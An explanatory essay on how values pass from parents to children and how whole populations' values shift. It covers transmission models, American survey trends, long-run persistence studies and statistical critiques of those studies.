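Jennings and Niemi found that American parents and their teenage children in 1965 gave eight social groups almost the same average ratings, but a parent's rating was a poor guide to their own child's. The first finding concerns population stability, which is how little the distribution of values in a whole society changes over time. The second concerns lineage fidelity, which is how well individual families keep their own values over generations. A society can have either one without the other.

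### From one generation's scores to the next

For a value on a numerical scale, a simple model is:

child's score = *a* + *r* × parent's score + chance

Here *r* is the regression slope, which equals the correlation if the two generations' answers vary equally. The constant *a* is the same for every family. Chance is everything else that makes children differ, such as friends, teachers and the other parent, and it averages zero.

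Lineage fidelity depends on *r*, but the population's average also depends on *a*, because the children's average is *a* + *r* × the parents' average.

In 1965, for example, parents rated big business at 64 on average and students rated it at 63, and the correlation between their ratings was .12. The spread of the ratings was very similar in both generations, so *r* is also about .12, and *a* must be 63 − .12 × 64, or about 55. Parents who rated big business at 90 would therefore have children who rated it at about 66 on average, and parents who rated it at 30 would have children who rated it at about 59. A 60-point difference between parents becomes a difference of about 7 points between their children, while the average for the whole group falls by only one point.

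Chance maintains the variety of opinion in the same way. With a slope of .12, differences between parents account for only about 1% of the variance in the children's ratings of big business. The other 99% comes from elsewhere, and without it nearly all the children would give about the same rating.

However, the average can shift between generations when children match their parents only weakly. The rank-order correlation between parents and children was .08 for views of big business and .12 for political cynicism, so families were about equally poor at passing on both. But the students were much less cynical than their parents' generation. About a fifth were more cynical than their own parents, and three times as many were less cynical.

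The slope also affects how fast a population settles. If *a* stays the same and *r* is below 1, the average moves towards *a*/(1 − *r*) and covers a fraction 1 − *r* of the remaining distance in each generation. With a slope of .12 it covers 88% of the distance in one generation, and with a slope of .9 only 10%. If *r* is exactly 1, the average shifts by *a* in every generation, however far it has already moved.

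### Two imaginary societies

Suppose 90% of the adults in each of two large societies are religious. In the first, each child copies the view of an adult picked at random from the whole society. A child then has a 90% chance of being religious whoever the parents are, so the slope is .90 − .90 = 0. Every later generation is also 90% religious.

In the second society, 80% of religious parents' children are religious, compared with 5% of secular parents' children. The slope is .80 − .05 = .75, which is higher than the Michigan families' slope for party. But the share of religious people falls from 90% in the parents' generation to 72.5% in the next (.90 × .80 + .10 × .05).

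| Generation | Religious in the first society | Religious in the second society |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 90% | 72.5% |
| 2 | 90% | 59.4% |
| 3 | 90% | 49.5% |
| 5 | 90% | 36.6% |
| 10 | 90% | 23.9% |

The religious share of the second society is heading for 20%. At that point, the number of people leaving religion in each generation (20% of the religious 20%) equals the number taking it up (5% of the secular 80%). Both are 4% of the population, so the share stops changing.

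Percentage agreement would not distinguish the two societies in the first generation. In the first society, 82% of children match their parent, entirely by chance, and in the second, 81.5% of children match theirs.

Random copying keeps the share of people holding each view steady in a large society, but it does not restore an earlier share. If a war cut the religious share of the first society to 50%, the share would stay at 50%. In a village of a hundred people, chance differences in who copies whom would move the share a little each generation, and eventually one view would die out.

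Party loyalties in 1965 are a real case between these extremes. Parents were 49% Democrat, 24% independent and 27% Republican, while their children were 43%, 36% and 21%. If every later generation switched parties at the same rates, the shares would settle at about 41%, 39% and 20%. After that, 42% of children in each generation would still differ from their parent, but the totals would stay the same. This calculation is not a forecast, because the children went on changing after 1965 and switching rates vary over time.

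### Copying a parent or a stranger

In Bisin and Verdier (2001), *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences*, two economists developed a model that combines family influence with copying from society. Its basic mechanism comes from earlier work by Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman in evolutionary biology:

1. Everyone has one of two traits, and a share *q* of the population has the first. Each parent has one child.
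2. The child takes the parent's trait with probability *d*₁ if the parent has the first trait and *d*₂ if the parent has the second.
3. Otherwise the child copies a random member of the parents' generation, who has the first trait with probability *q*.

A child leaves the first trait only if the parent fails to pass it on and the child then copies someone with the second. Such children make up *q*(1 − *d*₁)(1 − *q*) of their generation. By the same reasoning, (1 − *q*)(1 − *d*₂)*q* join the first trait. Subtracting the leavers from the joiners gives the change in the share:

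change in *q* = *q*(1 − *q*)(*d*₁ − *d*₂)

If 30% of the population has the first trait, and *d*₁ = .6 and *d*₂ = .5, that share grows by .3 × .7 × .1, or about two percentage points, in a generation. Change is slow when one trait is rare, because few children then meet anyone whose trait differs from their parents'.

The slope between parent and child in this model is *d*₁(1 − *q*) + *d*₂*q*, a weighted average of the two probabilities. So how closely children match their parents depends on how large *d*₁ and *d*₂ are, while change in the population depends on the difference between them. The slope is .1 if both are .1 and .9 if both are .9, but the shares stay the same in either case.

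The second imaginary society does not fit this model. If 90% of adults are religious, children of religious parents who copied a random adult instead would still be religious 90% of the time, so retention could not fall to 80%. Something outside the family must favour being secular. Bisin, Topa and Verdier (2004), in *Religious Intermarriage and Socialization in the United States*, estimated such a bias. They sorted Americans into Protestants, Catholics, Jews and "Others", most of whom had no religion. Children who did not take their religion directly from their family joined the Others about 16 percentage points more often than the group's share of the population would predict.

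### Why minorities may try harder

If *d*₁ and *d*₂ are fixed and unequal, the trait with the higher probability eventually takes over completely. That is hard to reconcile with groups such as the Basques, Catalans and Quebecois, who have long kept their languages and customs as minorities. Bisin and Verdier therefore let parents choose how much effort to put into passing on their trait.

Bisin and Verdier assume that parents care about their children but judge the children's lives by their own standards as parents. They call this imperfect empathy. A devout mother may want her son to be happy and still regret it if he is happily secular. Parents therefore want to pass on their own trait, but doing so takes time and money.

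Extra effort is worth less to a parent whose trait is common, because the child would probably pick it up anyway. Let *V* be how much a parent prefers a child with the same trait, and let the cost of effort be *d*²/2. A small increase in *d* raises the chance that the child keeps the trait by 1 − *q* times that increase. The parent stops where the extra benefit equals the extra cost, which gives:

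*d* = (1 − *q*) × *V*

Suppose *V* is .5 for everyone and one group makes up 10% of the population. Its parents choose a *d* of .45, while majority parents choose .05. About half of the minority's children keep its trait, compared with about 90% of the majority's. Yet the minority grows from 10% to 13.6% of the population in one generation, because the majority is nine times as large and so loses more children to the minority than it gains. Over time, each group's share becomes proportional to how much it cares. Two groups with equal *V* each end up with half the population, and a group that cares three times as much as the other ends up with three-quarters.

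*The Economics of Cultural Transmission and Socialization* (Bisin and Verdier, 2011) describes a case in which parents need outside help to pass on a trait, because a child takes it directly from them only if a randomly chosen role model also has it. Parents in a small minority then gain little from trying to pass it on, and the trait dies out if the group is below a certain size.

### What the tests show

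Bisin and colleagues fitted a version of the model to American survey data from 1972 to 1996, using differences in religious make-up between states. In their version, people also choose how hard to look for a spouse of their own faith, because two parents of the same religion are more likely to pass it on. When both parents had the same religion, the share of children who also had it was 92% for Protestants, 86% for Catholics and 93% for Jews. The Jewish figure comes from few families, perhaps only 27.

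Small minorities did make a great effort to pass on their religion. Even where their group was tiny, the estimated chance that a same-faith couple passed on its religion directly was about two-thirds for Protestants and Catholics and about 90% for Jews. But for Protestants and Catholics, effort rose as the group grew, apparently because raising a child in a faith is harder when few people nearby share it, and fell only once the group was about three-quarters of the population.

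Catholic schooling follows a similar curve. Bisin and Verdier report Danny Cohen-Zada's figures for the share of all pupils in a US county who attend Catholic schools, grouped by the Catholic share of the population. Dividing each figure by the midpoint of its population range gives a rough estimate of the share of Catholic families who use these schools.

| Catholics in the county | Pupils in Catholic schools | Rough share of Catholic pupils |
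|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 0.5% | 11% |
| 10–20% | 2.5% | 17% |
| 30–40% | 6.7% | 19% |
| 50–60% | 8.2% | 15% |
| 70–80% | 6.9% | 9% |
| 80–90% | 3.6% | 4% |

Catholic parents seem to rely less on Catholic schools where most of their neighbours are Catholic, as the model predicts. The figure for counties with few Catholics may be low because those counties often have no Catholic school. The last column assumes that every pupil in these schools is Catholic, and the last row is based on only 14 observations.

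Evidence from other countries is mixed. In Egypt, parents had less influence on their children's preferences about family size where more people already shared those preferences. But in Britain, parents took more interest in their children's education in better-educated neighbourhoods, which suggests that family and surroundings reinforce each other. Parents who care about education may also move to such neighbourhoods, though, and most of these studies have the same problem. In *Marriage, Fertility, and Cultural Integration in Italy*, Bisin and Tura used marriage, birth and separation records from 1995 to 2012 and estimated that ethnic minorities strongly prefer to pass on their own identity.

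Living in an integrated neighbourhood could weaken minorities' ethnic identity, which Bisin (2016) calls cultural conformity, or make them more determined to keep it, which the paper calls cultural distinction. An analysis of British ethnic minorities fits cultural distinction better. Where a group made up more than about 20% of a neighbourhood, a larger share went with weaker ethnic identity among its members.

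Forecasts depend heavily on whether families' effort responds to their group's size. When Bisin and colleagues held American marriage and transmission rates constant, Jews eventually disappeared from the projected population. When they let families respond to group size, the outcome depended on the initial religious mix. Starting with the mix in California or Texas, the population became about 90% Protestant and 10% Others. Starting with the mix in Illinois or New York, it eventually became entirely Jewish.

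These simulations, which take up to 45 generations to settle, are meant as illustrations rather than predictions. None settled with more than about 10% in the Others group, whereas about 29% of American adults had no religion by 2023–24. The simulations assume that preferences and the pull of non-religion stay constant, but at least one of these probably changed within a generation.

### How quickly likeness to an ancestor fades

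Applying the first equation twice gives the link between grandparent and grandchild:

grandchild's score = *a* + *r* × (*a* + *r* × grandparent's score + chance) + chance

The grandparent's score is multiplied by *r* twice, so its slope is *r*². After *n* generations the slope is *r* to the power *n*.

| Parent and child | Two generations | Three generations | Five generations | Ten generations |
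|---|---|---|---|---|
| .3 | .09 | .03 | .002 | under .001 |
| .5 | .25 | .13 | .03 | .001 |
| .7 | .49 | .34 | .17 | .03 |
| .9 | .81 | .73 | .59 | .35 |

If scores follow a normal distribution and their spread stays constant, these are also correlations. With a parent-child correlation of .5, parent and child fall on the same side of the median 67% of the time, grandparent and grandchild 58%, and great-grandparent and great-grandchild 54%. Even with a parent-child correlation of .9, the figure falls to 61% after ten generations.

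The same rule applies to yes-or-no traits. In the second imaginary society, 54% of a religious person's great-grandchildren are religious, compared with 12% of a secular person's. The gap is 42 points, or .75³.

Resemblance in real families may fade more slowly than this. If survey answers have a reliability of .6, a true parent-child correlation of .5 is measured as .3. Squaring .3 predicts a grandparent correlation of .09, but squaring the true .5 gives .25, which a survey would measure as .15. Grandparents may also have some influence of their own, as they seemed to in the Californian families.

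### Groups that keep their own average

The decay is also based on the assumption that every family is drawn back towards the same average. When *r* is below 1, children of parents with extreme views tend to be less extreme, which is called regression towards the mean. For a minority, it makes a large difference which mean its children move towards.

Suppose a nation averages 50 on a 100-point scale of religiosity, a small minority within it averages 70, and the slope is .4. If the minority's children regress toward the national average, the group's average falls to 58 in one generation, 53 in two and 51 in three. If they regress toward the group's own average, that average stays at 70, and a parent at 90 has a child at 78 on average, while a parent at 50 has a child at 62. Some families become less religious and others more so, but the group's average doesn't change. The slope within the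 group is .4 in both cases, so we can't tell from the slope which is happening.

Pooling different groups in one survey can also make families seem to pass on values more faithfully than they do. Two groups of equal size might average 30 and 70, each with a standard deviation of 15 and a parent-child correlation of .4. If each group keeps its own average, the parent-child correlation in the combined sample is .78. The correlation between ancestors and descendants never falls below .64, however many generations separate them, because they belong to the same group.

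Most groups have some contact with the rest of society. *Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission* (Bisin and Verdier, 2023) reviews models in which children move from their parent's position towards a weighted average of role models. If the weights are fixed and every group influences every other, at least indirectly, all groups normally end up the same, but this can take a very long time. If 90% of the minority's role models come from the group and 10% from the nation, the gap with the nation shrinks by 6% per generation. After ten generations (roughly 250 to 300 years), the group would still average about 61, even though the correlation between members and their ancestors within the group would have fallen to about .0001.

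Marrying within the group helps keep role models similar. In the American estimates for 1972 to 1996, more than 80% of Jews would marry other Jews even where they were a tiny minority.

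## How far whole populations' values have moved

In 1972 more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage, according to Kiley and Vaisey. Three decades later so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question. Over a similar period, opinion barely changed on whether a woman who can't afford another child should be able to have a legal abortion.

Most of the evidence on how whole populations' values have changed comes from two surveys. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, has run the General Social Survey in the United States since 1972. It generally keeps the wording of questions fixed so that answers from different years are comparable (NORC, *What's New in 2024*). The newest release runs to 2024, but some of the analyses below stop at 2016 or 2018. The World Values Survey has questioned people in more than a hundred countries,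 in seven waves between 1981 and 2022.

### Splitting a trend in two

A population's average can shift because living people change their minds or because cohort replacement brings in people with other views. Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, separate the two with a method that the sociologist Glenn Firebaugh published in 1989. It starts with a regression on everyone's answers:

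answer = constant + *b* × survey year + *c* × year of birth

Here *b* is how much people born in the same year shift with each calendar year, and *c* is how much each later birth year differs from the one before. The two parts of the trend are then:

change within cohorts = *b* × years between the surveys

cohort replacement = *c* × rise in the average year of birth

Suppose support for a policy rises by 0.5 points a year within every birth cohort, and is 0.25 points higher in each cohort than in the one born a year earlier. If the average adult's year of birth rises by 38 over 40 years, change within cohorts adds 20 points and the replacement of older cohorts by younger ones adds 9.5, about a third of the total.

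Generational replacement is slow because the average year of birth rises only about one year per calendar year. In this example, it can add little more than a quarter of a point a year. If opinion jumps ten points in two years, living people must have changed their answers.

Change within cohorts combines the effects of ageing and events, so this method doesn't separate age, period and cohort effects. Change within cohorts and cohort replacement can also shift opinion in opposite directions. Downey (2026) estimates that opposition to doctor-assisted death fell from more than 40% in the earliest American cohorts to 20% among people born in 2006. Within cohorts, opposition has generally risen since 1990, so the whole decline came from replacement.

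### Views that change as generations do

In 2016, Stephen Vaisey and Omar Lizardo compared the two sources of change across many General Social Survey questions. Kiley and Vaisey report that this study found most change in the population probably comes from cohort replacement, and their own panel data supported this. In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (2021), Vaisey and Kiley applied a different method to more than 500 questions and found even stronger evidence that people settle their views before adulthood.

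Vaisey (2023), in *Cohorts and Cultural Change*, estimates that about 85% of the change in attitudes toward interracial marriage came from younger cohorts replacing older ones. That figure depends partly on the assumptions of his statistical model.

Hout (2022), in *America’s Liberal Social Climate and Trends*, reached a more mixed result with 283 attitudes, behaviours and identities measured between 1972 and 2018. He grouped birth years into as many cohorts as there were surveys, because using more cohorts could have exaggerated their importance. Differences between cohorts exceeded change within cohorts for 69% of the items, but people within the same cohorts also became more liberal on half of the attitudes and opinions.

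Views on women's work changed mainly because younger cohorts replaced older ones. Each cohort up to those born in 1966 rejected the idea of the male breadwinner more firmly than the one before. Of the 283 questions, this one ranked 13th for change between cohorts and 162nd for change within them. Cohorts of Americans born since 1967 hold very similar views, so replacement will stop moving the average once the older cohorts have died.

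Acceptance of a close relative marrying a Black partner grew within cohorts, and the latest cohorts were about one standard deviation more accepting than the earliest. Part of the national trend on race came from a growing Hispanic and Asian population. Racial resentment, which Hout measures by agreement that Black Americans should work their way up "without special favors", hardly moved until about 2014.

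Downey estimates that the share of Americans who say most people can be trusted rose between the cohorts born in the 1900s and the 1940s, then fell by about 30 percentage points over the next 60 years of births. Within each cohort, trust stayed almost flat over time. He takes this as evidence that people learn trust or distrust in childhood. Kiley and Vaisey's panel data fit that reading fairly well, showing lasting change in trust only among people up to about 30.

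But trust could also stay flat within each cohort because two effects cancel out. If people gained 0.2 points of trust with each year of age and lost 0.2 with each calendar year, every cohort would stay level. Then only 18 of the 30 points would be a true difference between cohorts, and the other 12 would appear because later cohorts were younger when interviewed.

### When living people changed their minds

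Rosenfeld's *Moving a Mountain* (2017) compared 483 attitudes in the General Social Survey and found that approval of same-sex marriage had changed the most, rising from 11.6% in 1988 to 59.2% in 2016.

A related question, about the morality of same-sex relations, goes back to 1973. Until about 1990 every generation grew more hostile, which offset the arrival of more tolerant young people. The share of Americans who called such relations always wrong then fell from 77% in 1991 to 66% in 1993, far too fast for generational replacement to explain. From about 1992, groups with average ages of roughly 20, 40 and 60 all became more tolerant at the same time. Rosenfeld cites an estimate that replacement accounts for less than half of the total shift.

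Rosenfeld suggests two causes. Bill Clinton openly supported gay rights in his 1992 presidential campaign, when hardly any leading politician had done so, and gay and lesbian Americans were coming out in large numbers. In Newsweek polls, the share of adults who said they had a gay or lesbian friend or acquaintance rose from 23% in 1985 to 67% in 2008. In his model, knowing such a person raises the chance of supporting same-sex marriage from, say, 35% to 53%. But gay people are more likely to come out to friends they expect to be supportive, so some of that gap probably existed before they came out. Rosenfeld's controls for party, age, region and education reduce this problem but can't remove it.

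Views that people change as adults can also change back. Gallup, which words its question differently, found 27% support for legal same-sex marriage in 1996 and a peak of around 70% a few years ago, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Support has since slipped slightly. Fortune (2026) reports that only 37% of Republicans were in favour in May 2026, while the views of Democrats and independents were largely stable.

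Support for legalising marijuana may be a second exception. Kiley and Vaisey attributed its recent rise mainly to younger cohorts replacing older ones, but their method misses shifts that everyone shares. Hout reports that support rose from 17% in 1987 to 67% in 2018, and that people born after the 1950s differ little from those born in 1954. Replacement alone could hardly produce a 50-point rise when the cohorts are so alike.

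### Opinions that hardly moved

The share of Americans who thought that a poor woman who could not afford more children should be able to have a legal abortion fell from 49% in 1972 to 44% in 2016. One of Hout's abortion measures ranked 237th of 283 for total change. Belief in life after death, confidence in science, and views on whether success comes from luck or hard work also changed relatively little.

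Hout points out that opinion changed least on several of the issues that most divide the parties, including abortion, gun regulation and help for the poor. He leaves open whether conflict prevents change or lack of change adds to conflict. Opinions can also shift without changing the average, and Rosenfeld notes that views on abortion spread further apart while the average stayed flat.

Some views became less permissive. For example, the share of Americans who called extramarital sex always wrong rose from 69% in 1976 to 84% in 2018.

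### Does security change values?

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart proposed an explanation for many of these trends. In his theory, people care most about what was scarce when they were young, and keep those priorities as adults. People who grow up poor or in danger value order and obedience, while those who grow up secure put more weight on self-expression and personal freedom. When a country gets richer, its values should gradually become more liberal as younger generations replace older ones.

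Evidence from American recessions gives some support to the idea that hardship in youth has lasting effects. But Inglehart's theory does not explain why Americans of all ages changed their minds about gay rights at the same time, or why trust fell among those who grew up in the prosperous decades after 1945. Critics also object to his measure, in which people choose among national goals that include fighting rising prices, because their answers may depend on current inflation as well as on their childhood.

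Some scholars doubt that countries come to share the same values as they grow richer. The sociologist Shmuel Eisenstadt argued that countries modernise along their own paths, and the political scientist Samuel Huntington expected old divisions between civilisations to return.

The World Values Survey can be used to test whether countries' values are moving apart. For each question, the measure is the standard deviation of countries' average answers in each wave, which rises as countries diverge. Between 1981 and 2022, it tended to rise for 27 of 40 questions asked in every wave, covering 76 countries. The increase was 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable and 42% for whether obedience is an important quality in a child.

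Between the first survey of each country and the latest, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality fell from 39% to 18% among Australians and rose from 32% to 49% among Pakistanis.

Some gaps widened even though both countries moved in the same direction. Between about 2000 and 2020, acceptance of homosexuality, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from .49 to .74 in Canada and from .29 to .44 in Hong Kong, so the gap grew from .20 to .30. Hong Kong could be on the same path as Canada but moving more slowly, in which case the gap may eventually close. That explanation does not work for Pakistan, which moved away from Australia.

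The results support Inglehart's critics, at least outside the West. In Europe, richer countries have values further from the world's norm, mainly because they are more permissive, but there is no clear link between wealth and distance from the norm in Asia or Africa. Neighbouring countries' values have also become more alike.

Overall, however, countries' values have diverged only slightly, and mostly before the 2010s. The first survey waves covered few countries, so some of the early divergence could come from the changing sample. Among 33 countries surveyed in each of the last three decades of the study, values moved apart between the 1990s and the 2000s but not significantly afterwards.

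### Drift per generation

Percentage points are hard to compare across questions with different answer scales, so Rosenfeld also expressed each trend in standard deviations per year. Multiplying by 30 gives the drift in a generation. If answers follow a normal distribution with a constant spread, the overlap between two populations whose averages differ by *d* standard deviations is:

overlap = 2 × Φ(−*d*/2)

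Here Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. An overlap of 100% means the two sets of answers have the same distribution.

| Attitudes, 1972–2016 | Drift per year | Drift per generation | Overlap after one generation | Overlap after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of all 483 | .0064 | 0.19 | 92% | 85% |
| Abortion (average of 10) | .0066 | 0.20 | 92% | 84% |
| Race (average of 40) | .015 | 0.45 | 82% | 65% |
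| Gay rights (average of 6) | .022 | 0.66 | 74% | 51% |
| Same-sex marriage | .037 | 1.11 | 58% | 27% |

On a typical question, then, the answers of adults in the grandparents' day and adults in the grandchildren's day overlap by about 85%. The last column is an extrapolation, because researchers had tracked the average question for only 25 years. Its figure for same-sex marriage is probably too low, because support has already stopped rising. The drift for the slowest-moving questions may be slightly too high, because Rosenfeld ignored the direction of each trend and so counted random fluctuations as movement.

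For a yes-or-no question, the overlap is 100% minus the gap in percentage points. Downey estimates that Americans born in 1940 and those born in 2000, about two generations apart, overlap by roughly 70% on trust.

Drift of this size is small compared with the differences between parents and their children. If parents' and children's scores correlate at *r* and the population average does not move, a parent and child differ on average by 2√((1 − *r*)/π) standard deviations. For a correlation of .3, that is about 0.94, five times the median drift in a generation. Measurement error accounts for some of that gap, but most children would still differ from their parents by much more than the population shifts.

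Differences within families largely cancel out in the national average, but drift in that average can add up over generations. If the median attitude moved in the same direction for ten generations, it would shift by 1.9 standard deviations, and the overlap with the starting population would be 34%. If the direction were random each generation, the typical shift would be about 0.6 standard deviations, and the overlap would be 76%.

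The record since 1972 doesn't settle which is more realistic. Hout found that recent cohorts were more liberal than those born before 1930 on 60% of his measures and more conservative on only 5%, so most of the change has been in one direction. But support for legal marijuana fell in the 1980s before it rose, and trust rose from one birth cohort to the next for several decades before it fell.

### What surveys cannot show

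Opinion surveys of this kind go back only to the 1930s, about three generations. Information about earlier cohorts comes from their oldest survivors. The General Social Survey includes people born in 1884, but they were nearly 90 by the time they were surveyed, and nobody knows how they would have answered at 20.

The choice of questions also affects how much change researchers can find. Survey organisers drop questions once nearly everyone agrees, as they did with one on banning interracial marriage, so completed changes disappear from later data. They also rarely ask about something before it becomes controversial. The General Social Survey first asked about same-sex marriage in 1988, and no one polled Americans on slavery in 1850. Over centuries, the largest changes in values may be on questions nobody would have thought to ask at the start.

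The people who answer the surveys have changed too. The General Social Survey's response rate fell from 80% to about 60%, and it interviewed only in English until 2002. In the 1970s, interviewers did not ask Black respondents some of the questions about race.

Finally, people's attitudes can change without their values changing. In Rosenfeld's account, supporters of same-sex marriage in Massachusetts won their campaign by stressing love and commitment, which many of their opponents already valued. Some Americans who changed their survey answers on same-sex marriage may have applied an old value to a group they had previously left out, while others may have come to care less about religious rules, and we can't tell which from their answers alone.

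## Values that last for centuries

Opinion surveys cover only about three generations. To look further back, economists compare old records about a place or people with the attitudes of its current inhabitants or descendants. Several of these persistence studies conclude that values have lasted for hundreds of years, which is surprising because parents' and children's values match only modestly. Critics say that many of the results could be statistical accidents.

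### Four claims about the distant past

In *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013) tested the economist Ester Boserup's idea that ploughing gave men more power at home because it takes a lot of upper-body strength, and that the resulting norms outlasted the farming. They found that descendants of societies that used the plough have less equal views of gender roles, and that fewer of the women have jobs, run businesses or enter politics.

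Societies might have taken up the plough because men already dominated them. To address this, the researchers used differences in soil and climate, since some land suits crops that benefit much more from ploughing than other crops do, and their results held. But *Persistence*, a survey of this research (Voth 2020), notes that the story would have been more convincing with evidence that gender roles in these societies were already unequal in, say, 1900. If the difference emerged only after 1950, the plough would be an unlikely cause.

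Nunn and Wantchekon (2011), in *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa*, combined modern surveys with records of slave shipments and found that members of ethnic groups that lost more people to the trade are less trusting today. Few Europeans survived African diseases before the nineteenth century, so Africans did most of the capturing, and people had reason to distrust even neighbours and relatives. Groups with little trust may have been easier to raid, so Nunn and Wantchekon also predicted each group's losses from its historical distance to the coast, while accounting for how far from the coast each respondent now lives. This method works only if the ancestors' distance had no other effect on trust, and several checks supported that assumption.

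When the plague killed at least a third of Europe's population between 1348 and 1350, people in many German towns blamed the Jews and attacked them, while other towns left their Jewish communities alone. Voigtländer and Voth, in *Persecution Perpetuated*, compared how the two groups of towns treated Jews about 600 years later. The towns with plague-era pogroms had more violence against Jews in the 1920s, more support for the Nazi Party, higher deportation rates, more attacks on synagogues in 1938, and more letters from residents to the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer*. The link was weaker in cities with a lot of trade or immigration.

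*Long-Term Persistence*, by Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, compares northern Italian cities that governed themselves in the Middle Ages with northern cities that did not. Staying within the north helps separate the effect of self-government from other differences between northern and southern Italy. The formerly self-governing cities now have more nonprofit organisations per person, and Voth reports that they also have less cheating in national maths exams, by one measure. The suggested explanation is that self-government taught people to believe in their own abilities, and *Long-Term Persistence* reports that fifth-graders in these cities have more of this confidence.

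Voth trusts studies more when they measure the same trait in both periods, as the pogrom study does. The Italian study links a form of government to modern civic life, which leaves room for other explanations. Self-government probably made cities richer, and wealth may have helped sustain civic life. Access to the sea or a central place in the trade network could also have helped the same cities in the Middle Ages and today.

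### What immigrants' children bring with them

Unequal views of women may persist in a country because its laws are unequal, even if parents don't pass those views on. Economists try to separate the influence of laws from that of parents by studying immigrants' children. Two women born in Chicago to parents from different countries live under the same laws and look for work in the same city. If their views differ in the same way that views differ between their parents' countries, present-day American institutions can't be the reason.

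Voth cites Raquel Fernández and Alessandra Fogli, who found that the number of children in immigrant families in the United States was related to birth rates in the parents' country of origin. Alesina and colleagues found that even among people born and raised in the same country in Europe or North America, those whose ancestors farmed with ploughs hold less egalitarian beliefs about gender.

Nunn and Wantchekon made a similar comparison within Africa, using people who no longer live where their ancestors did. If bad local government or poverty caused the mistrust, these people should be about as trusting as their new neighbors. They found that most of the slave trade's effect on trust instead came from what people carried with them, such as norms and beliefs.

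These comparisons have limits. People who emigrate are not a random sample of their country, and immigrants often settle near one another, so a neighbourhood or a church may pass on the old values as much as parents do. Someone who moves at 15 may have learned mistrust from the poverty of the place they left. Families also bring their whole culture with them. If plough-using societies tended to share a religion, for example, their descendants in Chicago would still share it, and the comparison could not separate the effect of the plough from that of the religion.

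Immigrants' children are only one generation removed from the old country, but in *Culture*, Giavazzi, Petkov and Schiantarelli followed the descendants of European immigrants to the United States to the fourth generation and beyond. Deep personal religious values, some family and moral values, and political orientation moved very slowly towards the American norm. Attitudes to cooperation, redistribution, hard work, children's independence and premarital sex moved quickly, as did the frequency of religious practice. That fits the wider pattern of religious decline, in which people stop attending worship before they stop caring about religion.

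In the final version of their study, Giavazzi and colleagues conclude that values are less persistent than research limited to immigrants' children had suggested. How quickly values fade depends on the country the ancestors came from.

The quick change in attitudes to cooperation seems to conflict with the African and Italian studies, in which trust and civic habits last for centuries. Both findings could be right, because immigrants' grandchildren grow up mostly among people with different norms, while many Italians and Africans stayed among people whose ancestors had lived through the same events.

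### Stable climates and respect for tradition

Values do sometimes change abruptly. Giuliano and Nunn (2021), in *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change*, mention the Puritans who settled Providence Island, off Nicaragua, in the early seventeenth century and soon turned to privateering and large-scale slavery. To explain why some cultures last and others don't, they use a model from evolutionary anthropology:

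1. Each person chooses one of two actions, such as planting one of two crops. The right choice for the current environment gains them 1 and the wrong one loses them 1.
2. Some people work out the right choice for themselves, at a cost *c*. The rest follow tradition, which means copying a random member of the previous generation for free.
3. With probability *s*, the environment is disturbed between one generation and the next, and a coin toss decides which choice is now right.
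4. People pass on their approach to their children, and those who do better have more children. The mix stops changing when both approaches do equally well.

If nearly everyone copied, hardly anyone would check whether the tradition still worked, and copying would stop paying. Setting the two payoffs equal gives:

share who follow tradition = (*c* − *s*) / (*c* × (1 − *s*))

If finding out costs 0.5, about 89% of people follow tradition when the chance of a disturbance is 10%, 57% do when it is 30%, and nobody does when it is 50% or more.

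To test this, Giuliano and Nunn used reconstructions of past climate. They divided the years from 500 to 1900 into seventy 20-year generations, calculated the average temperature anomaly in each, and measured how much these averages varied. They then matched the results to the places where ethnic groups had traditionally lived.

People whose ancestors lived in more changeable climates put less weight on tradition in the World Values Survey. In their countries, women's employment, polygamy and cousin marriage also followed historical patterns less closely. In the United States, the children of immigrants from such countries were less likely to marry someone of the same ancestry or speak their ancestral language at home. Indigenous people in the United States and Canada were less likely to speak their traditional language if they came from less stable climates.

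Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (*Understanding cultural persistence and change*, 2026) compared the text of Giuliano and Nunn's study with its computer code and found several major inconsistencies. The journal has published a correction that deals with some of them. When Bertoli and colleagues brought the code into line with the text, the relationship between climate and tradition became "more nuanced". They examined only the regressions on individuals, so their criticism does not apply directly to the comparisons between countries.

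### Why unrelated maps can match

Neighbouring places tend to be alike, which statisticians call spatial autocorrelation. Suppose a country has 100 towns, 25 in each of four regions. People eat rye bread in two of the regions and wheat bread in the other two. They also wear caps in two regions and hats in the other two, and nothing connects bread with headgear. There are six ways to choose which two regions wear caps. In one of them, caps go with rye everywhere, and in another, caps go with wheat everywhere, so there is a one in three chance that bread predicts headgear in all 100 towns. A researcher who treated the towns as 100 separate cases would see overwhelming evidence of a link, but there are really only four cases.

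Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, show the same problem in a less extreme form. They scattered 250 imaginary towns over a square and gave each town a score from each of two unrelated random maps, on which nearby places had similar values. They then used one score to predict the other. In one example the t-statistic, an estimate divided by its standard error, was −3.8. Results beyond 2 in either direction normally count as significant. The usual formula gives a result like this odds of about 1 in 10,000, but results at least as extreme came up one time in ten in the simulations. For estimating an average, the 250 towns provided about as much information as 12 independent ones.

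Kelly had raised the issue in a 2019 paper with the same title. He replaced the variables in more than twenty published studies with random maps of this kind, which often did as well as the real historical data.

Conley and Kelly later tested 30 studies more elaborately. They added a flexible function of longitude and latitude to each regression to account for broad geographical patterns. They also divided the map into a few large blocks, usually four, and treated the blocks as the independent cases. With only four blocks, a t-statistic has to reach 3.2 to count as significant.

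The table shows the p-value for one main result from each study. A p-value is the chance of finding a link at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect. Researchers usually look for a p-value below .05.

| Historical cause and modern outcome | Original method | With simple regional trends | Conley and Kelly's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plough use and women's employment | under .001 | .045 | .18 |
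| Slave trade and trust in neighbours | under .001 | under .001 | .58 |
| Medieval pogroms and Nazi votes | .012 | .012 | .07 |
| Unstable climate and weight on tradition | .011 | .28 | .07 |

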